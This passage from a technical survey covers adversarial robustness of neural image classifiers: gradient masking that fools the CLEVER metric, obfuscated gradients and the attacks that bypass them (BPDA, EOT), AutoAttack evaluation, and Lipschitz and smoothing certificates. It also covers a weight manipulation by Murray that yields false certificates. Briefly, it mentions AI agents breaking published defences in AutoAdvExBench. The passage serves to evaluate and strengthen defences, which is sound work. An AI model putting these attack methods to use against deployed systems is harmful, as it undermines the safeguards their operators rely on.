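| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | runner-up | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |

In the last four rows, the average score exceeds the average distance at which the attack succeeded, which would be impossible if the score were a true lower bound for every image. On ImageNet, the score exceeded the attack's distance for 15% to 25% of images with Inception-v3 and at most 4% with the other two networks. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small on Inception-v3.

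The score can also mislead about a defence such as the bounded ReLU, an activation that stops rising above a cap. In a test where any wrong class counted as a successful attack, the bounded ReLU raised the average MNIST score from 0.721 to 0.833, which Weng and colleagues interpreted as greater resilience. But the average attack distance fell from 1.500 to 1.337. Flat stretches above the cap may have lowered the sampled gradients without moving the decision boundary outwards.

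CLEVER also loses the derivative's main advantage, which is that it takes little computation. CLEVER needs 512,000 gradients per image for each target class, while measuring the derivative at the image itself needs only one.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* adds a version based on the curvature formula, with K estimated by sampling Hessians. On a small CIFAR-10 network, neither version was consistently better. The curvature version gave the higher score for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but the original gave the higher score for 76% when the target was random. Average attack distances were about four to seven times the average scores.

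### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that sampling can fail completely. Take an ordinary, vulnerable network and round its input first, using

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

where "ceil" rounds up to the next whole number and c is the number of steps per unit of brightness. With c = 255, the rounding merely stores each pixel at the usual 8-bit precision. The network's predictions hardly change, and neither does its vulnerability.

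Turning a network's function into a staircase makes its derivative zero everywhere except at the jumps, where random samples land with probability zero. Every gradient that CLEVER samples is therefore zero, so it gives the network the highest possible score, as it would for a constant function.

CLEVER assumes a Lipschitz continuous function, which a staircase is not. Goodfellow addresses this by replacing each jump with a steep linear ramp. The function is then Lipschitz continuous, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a point on one as small as desired.

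The ramps must be extremely narrow to fool CLEVER on an image. If they occupy a fifth of each step, as in Goodfellow's drawing, their slope is 5 and about a fifth of the pixels in any sample are on one, so the gradient's ℓ2 norm rises by a factor of about √5 and the score falls. CLEVER is fooled only if no pixel in any sample lands on a ramp. Its samples for a CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion pixel values in total, so the ramps must occupy much less than one part in 1.6 billion of each step.

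Ramps that narrow are thinner than the gaps between neighbouring 32-bit numbers at ordinary brightness values, so 32-bit arithmetic would turn most of the ramps back into jumps. Goodfellow's third argument is that computers store numbers with a finite number of bits, so a computed function can change only in jumps and is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous. CLEVER's assumptions therefore never hold exactly in practice. For many networks the jumps are too fine to matter, but the derivative of a saturated sigmoid can round to zero, which has the same effect as the staircase. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user who sees a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed.

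Staircase functions also occur in networks that nobody designed to resist attack. Engineers often quantise a network, rounding its numbers to fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. According to *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, which makes quantised models look resistant to simple gradient attacks. Attackers can avoid this problem by preparing adversarial examples on a full-precision copy of the model.

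### The reply from CLEVER's authors

*On Extensions of CLEVER* is also a reply to Goodfellow. Weng and colleagues argue that a saturated softmax doesn't affect CLEVER, because it uses logits. They add that CLEVER samples widely around the image, so some samples are likely to fall outside any small region where the gradient is uninformative. They also say that the person running CLEVER normally knows how the network works and can treat a staircase as a special case.

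For the staircase created by rounding, an attack can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It keeps the rounding when running the network but treats the derivative of the rounding as 1 when computing the gradient, because rounding barely changes the input.

Weng and colleagues tested whether hiding gradients inflates the score, using a 121-layer ImageNet network and two kinds of preprocessing that hide them. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with JPEG. Neither kind of preprocessing inflated the score, which they say resolves the concern.

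CLEVER can handle a staircase function if the user knows about the staircase and removes its effect on the gradient. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user can find and remove whatever hides the gradient. He had objected mainly to failures that nobody notices. Using logits doesn't help if units deeper in the network saturate.

The corrected CLEVER score skips the rounding, so it measures the slope of the network alone. But rounding can magnify a change in the input. For example, reducing 8 bits to 3 turns brightness level 31 into 0 and leaves level 32 at 32, so a change of one level becomes a change of 32. A change that is safe for the network alone may therefore be unsafe for the whole system.

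People kept using CLEVER despite the dispute. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of an open-source library, includes it as a ready-made metric. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) accepts that masking makes CLEVER overestimate robustness and finds that rescaling a quantised network helps only if the scaling factor is chosen well. Two methods of choosing the factor improved the CLEVER scores, while a small fixed factor made them worse.

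### Gradient masking and its kinds

A staircase is one example of gradient masking. Goodfellow also lists gradients that are small, point in the wrong direction or are too noisy to use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by the design of a defence, and distinguishes it from cases in which a network learns during training to mislead gradient-based attacks.

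| Kind of obfuscated gradient | Typical cause | Way round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| shattered | rounding or another step with no useful derivative, or numerical error | BPDA, which substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the derivative |
| stochastic | random changes to the input or the network | averaging the gradient over many random draws, called Expectation over Transformation (EOT) |
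| vanishing or exploding | a very long chain of computation, such as an optimisation loop run on each input | rewriting the problem in terms of another variable with usable gradients |

Only some forms of gradient masking make the derivative small. Exploding gradients are extremely large, and a randomised network can have a large gradient that points in a different direction on each run. Masking can therefore make a derivative-based measure overstate or understate robustness, although a defence that produces small gradients is the most likely to be mistaken for a robust one.

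Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at the ICLR 2018 conference as robust to attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits set in the original papers. One of the other two, the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to 0.031.

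Finlay and Oberman write that researchers now treat defences based on small gradients with "a healthy dose of skepticism", so they tested their own gradient penalty with attacks that don't use gradients.

### Signs that a network is masking its gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking. A white-box attacker has access to the whole network, including its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

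- **A single-step attack beats an iterative one.** Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, unless misleading gradients trap the iterative attack.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** More information should not make an attacker less successful.
- **An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails.** Such an attacker could replace the image altogether, so only a faulty search can fail.
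- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Random perturbations are usually a very inefficient way to look for them.
- **A larger perturbation limit doesn't increase the attack's success.** The larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one and many more.

Checking for any of these signs of masking requires comparing attacks, so the size of the derivative is not enough. Athalye and colleagues caution that the list may not cover every case of masking.

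Many later papers treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add, is a counterexample because it shows none of them. On 100 ImageNet classes, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 50.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Adding the noise to its weights appeared to raise this to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the defence had made the network less robust.

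Smooth behaviour during an attack is not reliable evidence of robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* tracked PGD attacks step by step on 3,000 correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images per network. It measured how quickly the loss rose and how consistent the gradient's direction was between steps, which indicates how close to linear the loss is along the attack's path. These measurements looked similar for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better, but that comes close to measuring robust accuracy directly.

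### A smooth network that hides its gradients

A network can mask its gradients without rounding, noise inside its layers or an unusually long computation. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. The front end is fully differentiable and has a shortcut from input to output, which usually helps gradients pass through. They kept the classifier fixed and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, with a very small learning rate.

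The front end hardly changed the images or the classifier's accuracy, but it defeated gradient attacks. A ResNet-18 classifier with the front end was 91% accurate on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 88% accurate under 50-step PGD. Accuracy fell to zero when PGD skipped the front end while computing gradients.

A function can stay close to the identity while its derivative is often far from 1. For example, x + 0.002 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.002, but its derivative swings between −1 and 3. At some points the derivative has the wrong sign, so an attack that follows it moves away from the nearest error. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults and credit gradient masking for their front end's resistance to attack, but they do not establish that the front end works exactly as in this example.

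They then combined front ends with adversarially trained classifiers, and built ensembles that choose one of three such networks at random for each query. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8/255. AutoAttack includes Square, a black-box attack that uses random search. The last column shows results from an adaptive test, which creates adversarial examples on the classifier alone and then feeds them to the complete model.

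| Model and limit used to train its classifier | No attack | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square added | Adaptive test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one network, 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| ensemble, 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| one network, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| ensemble, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The ensemble in the second row scored 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under the adaptive test. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, scored 71.1%. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but people can run AutoAttack on these models themselves, and Boytsov and colleagues say AutoAttack's warning about randomness is easy to miss.

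Square exposed much of the masking in a single network because it needs no gradients. It achieved little against the ensemble, probably because the model changes from query to query, so it is hard to determine which changes to the image helped. Randomness thus removed one of the standard warning signs of masking, but another remained. The accuracy of models with a front end fell slowly as the perturbation limit grew and stayed above zero even when every pixel could take any value.

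### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test. It combines FAB and Square with two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard, and Yu and colleagues use it for all their results. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) pairs it with a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to use varied attacks, adapt them to the defence and confirm that they have converged.

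Researchers often shorten the test to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which gives accuracies about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. That error is tiny compared with the 73-point error for the ensemble in the table, which extra steps might not have fixed, however many were added.

Testing at only one perturbation size is another weakness, because a failed attack and a robust network give the same result. *Adversarial Frontiers* instead combines attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, which gives robust accuracy at every size. Plotting accuracy against perturbation size then shows whether the curve levels off above zero, which is a sign of masking.

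Gradient-free attacks are another common check. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the outputs at randomly perturbed inputs. SPSA was the weaker attack on every model except a classifier with a Laplace kernel, which the study concludes was masking its gradients. The comparison is better at detecting masking than at ruling it out, because SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples per estimate for images with 784 pixels and so might have done worse than PGD even on a model with somewhat misleading gradients.

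*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks attack implementations by how well they reveal a model's worst-case errors. The paper argues that flawed tests can invalidate any robustness claim based on them.

None of these standard procedures replaces an attack designed for the specific defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that such attacks have defeated. It also reports that leaderboards have banned random and non-differentiable components because these components make robustness hard to evaluate. That rule would have excluded Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles but not their single networks, which are deterministic and differentiable.

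Designing an attack for each defence takes expert time, and language models may be able to do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) measured how often AI agents could break published defences without help. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Current models can probably do better.

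## Lipschitz constants: bounding the derivative everywhere

A derivative measured at one input, or at thousands of sampled inputs, can miss a steep region nearby. A Lipschitz constant avoids this problem because it is an upper bound on the derivative's size throughout a region. Comparing it with the margin gives a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. It is hard to find a constant small enough for that distance to be useful.

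### The margin certificate

Let F(x) be the vector of a network's logits, and suppose it has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of L, so that a perturbation δ changes the vector by at most L‖δ‖. If the margin at x is m, the prediction cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 L)

The proof takes four steps.

1. Let v be the change in the logits, F(x + δ) − F(x). Its length is at most L‖δ‖.
2. The gap between the predicted class y and any other class j changes by v_y − v_j.
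3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most √2‖v‖. It reaches that limit when one logit falls by ‖v‖/√2, the other rises by the same amount and the rest stay still.
4. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. It starts at m or more, so it is still positive if ‖δ‖ is below m/(√2 L).

The toy classifier's logits are linear, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its Jacobian, 3.66. With a margin of 1, the certified radius is 1/(1.414 × 3.66) = 0.193. This is slightly less than the true distance to the decision boundary, 0.2, because the bound allows for the worst possible split of the change between two logits.

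Brau and colleagues give the rule for other norms. If input and output changes are both measured in ℓ∞, the factor √2 becomes 2, because one logit can fall by Lε while another rises by Lε.

The same L applies to every input, so once L is known, certifying an input takes one pass through the network. A network's certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs for which its prediction is correct and certified at that radius. This can never exceed the true robust accuracy, unlike an estimate from attacks.

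### A local version

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, replaced the global constant with the steepest slope in a ball around the input. Take a ball of radius R. For each other class j, let G_j(R) be the largest dual norm, anywhere in that ball, of the gradient of the predicted logit minus logit j. The prediction cannot change within

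min(R, smallest value over j of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / G_j(R))

Every R gives a valid guarantee, so one can pick the R that gives the largest.

For the function 1 − 0.1x − 100 × max(0, x − 0.05), the global constant guaranteed a distance of only 0.01, although the true distance is 0.06. In a ball around x = 0 that stops just short of the kink at 0.05, the steepest slope is 0.1, so the local bound guarantees a distance of almost 0.05. The local version also uses the gradient of the difference between two logits, which tightens the bound by removing the factor √2. For the toy classifier, it gives exactly 0.2.

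The local bound is much harder to compute. Finding the steepest point in a ball means searching thousands of dimensions for every input and every competing class. A proof needs an upper bound on G_j(R), which an estimate from samples, like CLEVER's, doesn't guarantee.

### Multiplying layer by layer

The usual way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to bound each layer's constant and multiply the bounds. This works because the constant of g(f(x)) is at most the constant of g times the constant of f, as Luo and colleagues prove. A linear layer's ℓ2 constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and the constant of ReLU is 1, so the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the constant of a ReLU network.

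This bound can be very loose. Take a network with two inputs and two layers:

- The first layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, then applies ReLU.
- The second layer multiplies the first result by 0.1 and the second by 10.

Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But the network computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), so its true constant is 1. For a margin of 1, the product bound gives a certified radius of 0.007, while the true constant gives 0.707. The product bound is loose because it multiplies the layers' largest stretches as if they applied to the same direction, but here the second layer stretches least the direction that the first stretches most.

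Small errors compound with depth. If the bound is twice the true stretch at each of 20 layers, the product is about a million times too large. Errors in the activations' constants compound in the same way. Luo and colleagues found that earlier work had given the sigmoid a constant of 1, when the correct value is 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, correcting this lowers the product bound by a factor of about a million.

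Computing the exact constant is impractical for large networks. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off, and the slope depends on which units are on. A network with 300 units has about 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations. Many never occur for any input, but working out which ones do is itself difficult.

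### Networks with a constant of 1

The alternative is to design the network so that the product bound is small and nearly tight. Most such designs give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product is also 1.

The preferred linear layer is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing any distances. It stretches every direction equally, so the mismatch in the two-layer example cannot arise. ReLU also has a constant of 1, but it sets negative values to zero and so shrinks many distances. Designers often replace it with MaxMin, which puts the larger value first in each pair. This only reorders the values, so the vector keeps its length.

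Preserving distances matters because the certificate underestimates the distance to the decision boundary wherever the network's gradient is smaller than its Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that if a smooth two-class score has a gradient of length exactly 1 around the boundary, the score near the boundary equals the distance to it, so the certificate is exact there.

An ordinary training step would make an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they impose the constraint:

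- **In the loss.** A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls each weight matrix W towards orthogonality, but it does not guarantee that W gets there.
- **In the layer.** The network learns unrestricted numbers and a formula converts them into an orthogonal matrix. BRONet, a network that Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced, uses I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. This matrix reverses the directions spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular directions alone.
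- **In the optimiser.** Each update multiplies the matrix by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, so the result is orthogonal too. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with up to two billion parameters this way.

Convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights across an image, are harder to constrain. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves distances only if its grid has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses fixed shifts to combine information from neighbouring positions and learns orthogonal matrices instead of convolution weights.

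### Why a small constant also needs a large margin

A network that gives every class almost the same score can easily have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its certified radii are close to zero. Brau and colleagues plotted the margins of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 fell from 10.2 at the image to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of roughly 146. The other network had a constant of 1 and a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

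The second network's margin was 30 times smaller, yet its prediction was safe more than three times as far from the image. The real difference may be larger, because 0.07 is the distance to a known error for the first network, whose nearest error could be closer, while 0.24 is a guaranteed minimum for the second.

Training therefore has to raise the margin explicitly. One method subtracts an offset from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. Certifying a radius of 0.25 with L = 1 requires a margin of 0.354. If the offset is also 0.354, training treats an example with exactly that margin as a tie. With two classes, the example's loss is then 0.69 instead of 0.53, and the gradient pushing the margin up is larger.

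Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every example a large margin, so the loss should not reward margins without limit. Their logit annealing loss applies an offset and then multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the correct class's probability after the offset and β is a hyperparameter. This reduces the weight of examples that already have large margins. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius rose modestly, from 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy to 0.275 with an added term that rewards every margin equally and 0.284 with logit annealing.

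### What current networks certify

The table shows the two designs' certified accuracy in ℓ2. Papers usually give the three radii as 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. "Extra" means that training also used images made by a generative model.

| Data set | Network | No attack | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
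| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, extra | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, extra | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

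A separate LipNeXt model, trained for larger perturbations, certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1. Its accuracy without an attack was 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the model in the table. The best earlier network in Hu and colleagues' comparison certified 14.2% at that radius.

These radii are small when spread over a whole image. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of length 0.14 could change every pixel value by about 0.65 of a brightness level, on a scale of 0 to 255. On a 224 by 224 colour image, even a radius of 1 allows a uniform change of about 0.66 of a level. But Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's predictions with perturbations averaging about 0.2, so a guarantee at 0.28 or 0.42 is a substantial improvement.

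Larger networks and more training data both help, but enlarging a network without adding data can lower its certified accuracy. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such falls to overfitting on a small data set, and adding the generated images reversed them. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

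### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound without constraining the network. It turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier that averages f's answers under noise. Given an input x, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most common class.

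Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common class, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Both depend on x. Brau and colleagues describe a theorem of Salman and colleagues that gives Φ⁻¹(p_A) a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, where Φ is again the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. The same holds for Φ⁻¹(p_B). Moving the input can therefore lower the first and raise the second by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the gap between them closes at a rate of at most 2/σ. The smoothed prediction is safe up to

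(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If σ is 0.25 and the two probabilities are 99% and 1%, this radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58.

The constant 1/σ comes from the case of a flat decision boundary. At distance r from such a boundary, Φ⁻¹ of the probability that noise leaves the class unchanged is r/σ, which is the relation Ford and colleagues used to estimate distances. This value falls by exactly 1/σ for each unit of movement towards the boundary, and no other shape of boundary makes it fall faster. Unlike their estimate, the smoothing guarantee needs no assumption about the boundary, because it applies to the averaged classifier.

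The constant 1/σ doesn't depend on the base classifier f. Used on its own, f can be a step function, with a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and still be completely vulnerable to worst-case perturbations. Good behaviour under noise gives a worst-case guarantee only for the smoothed classifier.

Larger noise raises the radius for given probabilities, but it also makes the noisy images harder to classify. The probabilities must be estimated from a finite number of draws, which limits the radius further. If σ is 0.25 and every draw returns the same class, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is about 0.62 with 1,000 draws and about 0.95 with 100,000.

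Hu and colleagues object that smoothing certificates can be wrong, typically with up to a 0.1% probability, and that each one takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network. Most studies have therefore tested smoothing on at most 1,000 images. A certificate from a network with a known Lipschitz constant takes one pass and has no sampling error. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list both methods as the current leaders for ℓ2 perturbations.

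They add that smoothing's ℓ2 guarantees, when converted to ℓ∞, give state-of-the-art certificates. The conversion divides the radius by the square root of the number of coordinates, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 guarantees that the prediction stays the same if each coordinate changes by at most 0.0105, or just under three brightness levels.

### Large constants without fragility

A network with a small Lipschitz constant and a large margin is provably robust, but one with a large constant may also be robust, because its steepest part may be far from any input that matters.

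Suppose one class occupies x ≤ −1 and the other x ≥ 1, and the score is 1000x, clipped to stay between −1 and 1. A network with two ReLU units can compute this score exactly. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000 because the score is steep near zero, so the global certified radius for any input from either class is 0.001. But the score is flat around all of these inputs, and they are at least 1 away from the decision boundary at x = 0.

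In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2020) prove that the first two steps can both fail in the argument that large layer norms make a network fragile. The three steps are that large layer norms imply a large global Lipschitz constant, that a large global constant implies large local constants near the data, and that large local constants imply changed predictions.

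For the first step, they show that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of zero. One example is ReLU(−c × ReLU(cx)) with c > 0. Each layer has norm c, but the inner ReLU's output is never negative, so multiplying it by −c never gives a positive number, and the outer ReLU always outputs zero.

For the second, they prove that a network can have perfect robust accuracy at ε and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, provided only that inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart.

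Liang and Huang go further and argue that a small global constant can reduce accuracy. Their example is that no function with a constant of 1 fits 1/x well between 0.5 and 1, where the size of the slope reaches 4. But this example is about predicting numbers, and it doesn't show that classification needs a large constant, because a classifier could divide its scores by 4 and make the same predictions. In the one-dimensional task above, the score x has a constant of 1, classifies every input correctly and certifies a radius of at least 1.

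Their experiments tested whether reducing layer norms makes ordinary CIFAR-10 networks more robust. They trained four architectures with several penalties and constraints on the norms, then ran AutoAttack with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value, because robust accuracy was almost zero at 4/255. A ResNet-18 trained without any penalty kept 37.0% accuracy. The strongest penalty on its ℓ∞ layer norms lowered this to 20.0%. Limiting the singular values of its layers to 1.5 raised it to 43.2%, but a tighter limit of 0.5 gave 35.2%.

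They also found that adversarially trained networks had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks. Layer norms are therefore a poor guide to robustness. However, the study did not report margins, and smaller weights can shrink the margin along with the slope, so the results don't separate the two effects.

Another comparison in the paper is less persuasive because it used a different norm and a much larger perturbation than the network's constraint was designed for. Liang and Huang ran AutoAttack on a published network with orthogonal layers and measured 8.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained network at the time. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within that limit can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, several times the radii at which such networks are usually certified.

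Even a large local Lipschitz constant is not enough to determine which of two networks is more robust. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained WideResNet image classifiers of several widths with TRADES, a form of adversarial training in which a setting λ controls how strongly the network is penalized for changing its output under attack. They estimated the local Lipschitz constant during training by recording the largest ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient over the steps of each attack. The estimate was generally larger in wider networks.

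They also derived an upper bound on the gradient that grows with the square root of the width. The bound can grow even if the gradient doesn't, so the measurements are stronger evidence that the gradient grows.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. "Stable" is the share of test images whose prediction the attack did not change, whether or not that prediction was right.

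| Width | λ | Correct without attack | Stable | Correct under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

With λ fixed at 6, the widest network was the least stable, but its accuracy under attack was more than six percentage points higher than the narrowest network's. It classified more images correctly without an attack, and fewer of its stable predictions were wrong. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks need a larger λ. Raising λ to 18 made the widest network more stable and increased its accuracy under attack.

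### Certificates that fail in floating-point arithmetic

The proof of the margin certificate assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. Rounding can introduce errors when a program computes the Lipschitz constant or when the network runs.

Power iteration, a common method for computing spectral norms, is subject to the first kind of error. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below. For a matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 1, starting from the vector (0.1, 0.995), the first estimate is 1.41 and the second is 9.95. A program that stopped after the first estimate would certify a radius seven times too large.

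Gram iteration avoids this error because its estimates approach the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and repeatedly squares the matrix so that the largest stretch dominates the Frobenius norm. For the same matrix, the first two estimates are 10.05 and 10.0002.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors of this general kind in the reference code for GloRo, a method for training networks with certificates. They found them while building a formally verified certifier, a program with a machine-checked proof that it follows its specification. According to Brau and colleagues, one demonstration produced a model certified as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

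Approximate methods can also break the constraint during training. Lai and colleagues report that two earlier kinds of orthogonal layer can have a constant above 1, one because it cuts off an infinite series and the other because its iterations become unstable. Brau and colleagues raise a similar concern about LipNeXt, which trains with low-precision arithmetic, so whether its constant is valid depends on rounding throughout training.

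Even when the Lipschitz constant is computed correctly, the network's own arithmetic is still rounded. As Goodfellow had in criticising CLEVER, Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this rounding stops the computed network from being a Lipschitz function. One might hope that certificates are conservative enough to absorb such small errors.

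Murray tested Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier, which computes its Lipschitz constants and performs its checks in exact arithmetic. A search close to the decision boundary found false certificates for 32-bit MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between about 0.0004 and 0.009. An attack on certified test images found no false certificates at the radii normally used for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3.

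An adversary who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a bias of 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and a compensating bias to the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two almost cancel, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant, so the certifier treats the network almost as before. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so each rounding can introduce an error of up to about 0.03, which remains after the large values cancel.

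The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found that 24 of these had an image within that distance for which the network's prediction was different. The same manipulation produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. The search could have missed other false certificates.

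To fix this, Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the certified ball. The margin must exceed the combined effect of the input change and the rounding. The new check rejected every certificate for which the searches had found a counterexample, and it took only milliseconds per input. It certified noticeably fewer images only on CIFAR-10, and most of that loss disappeared when Murray tightened the rounding bound using measurements from a high-precision run of the network before deployment. A proof assistant checked the mathematics, but the certificates come from a separate Python program that has not been proved correct.

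## Low sensitivity at most inputs and errors close to all of them

Studies usually report the average derivative over a test set. This average can be small even when the derivative is very large at a few inputs. A network can even be flat at almost every input and still have an error close to almost every input.

### Mean, median and tail

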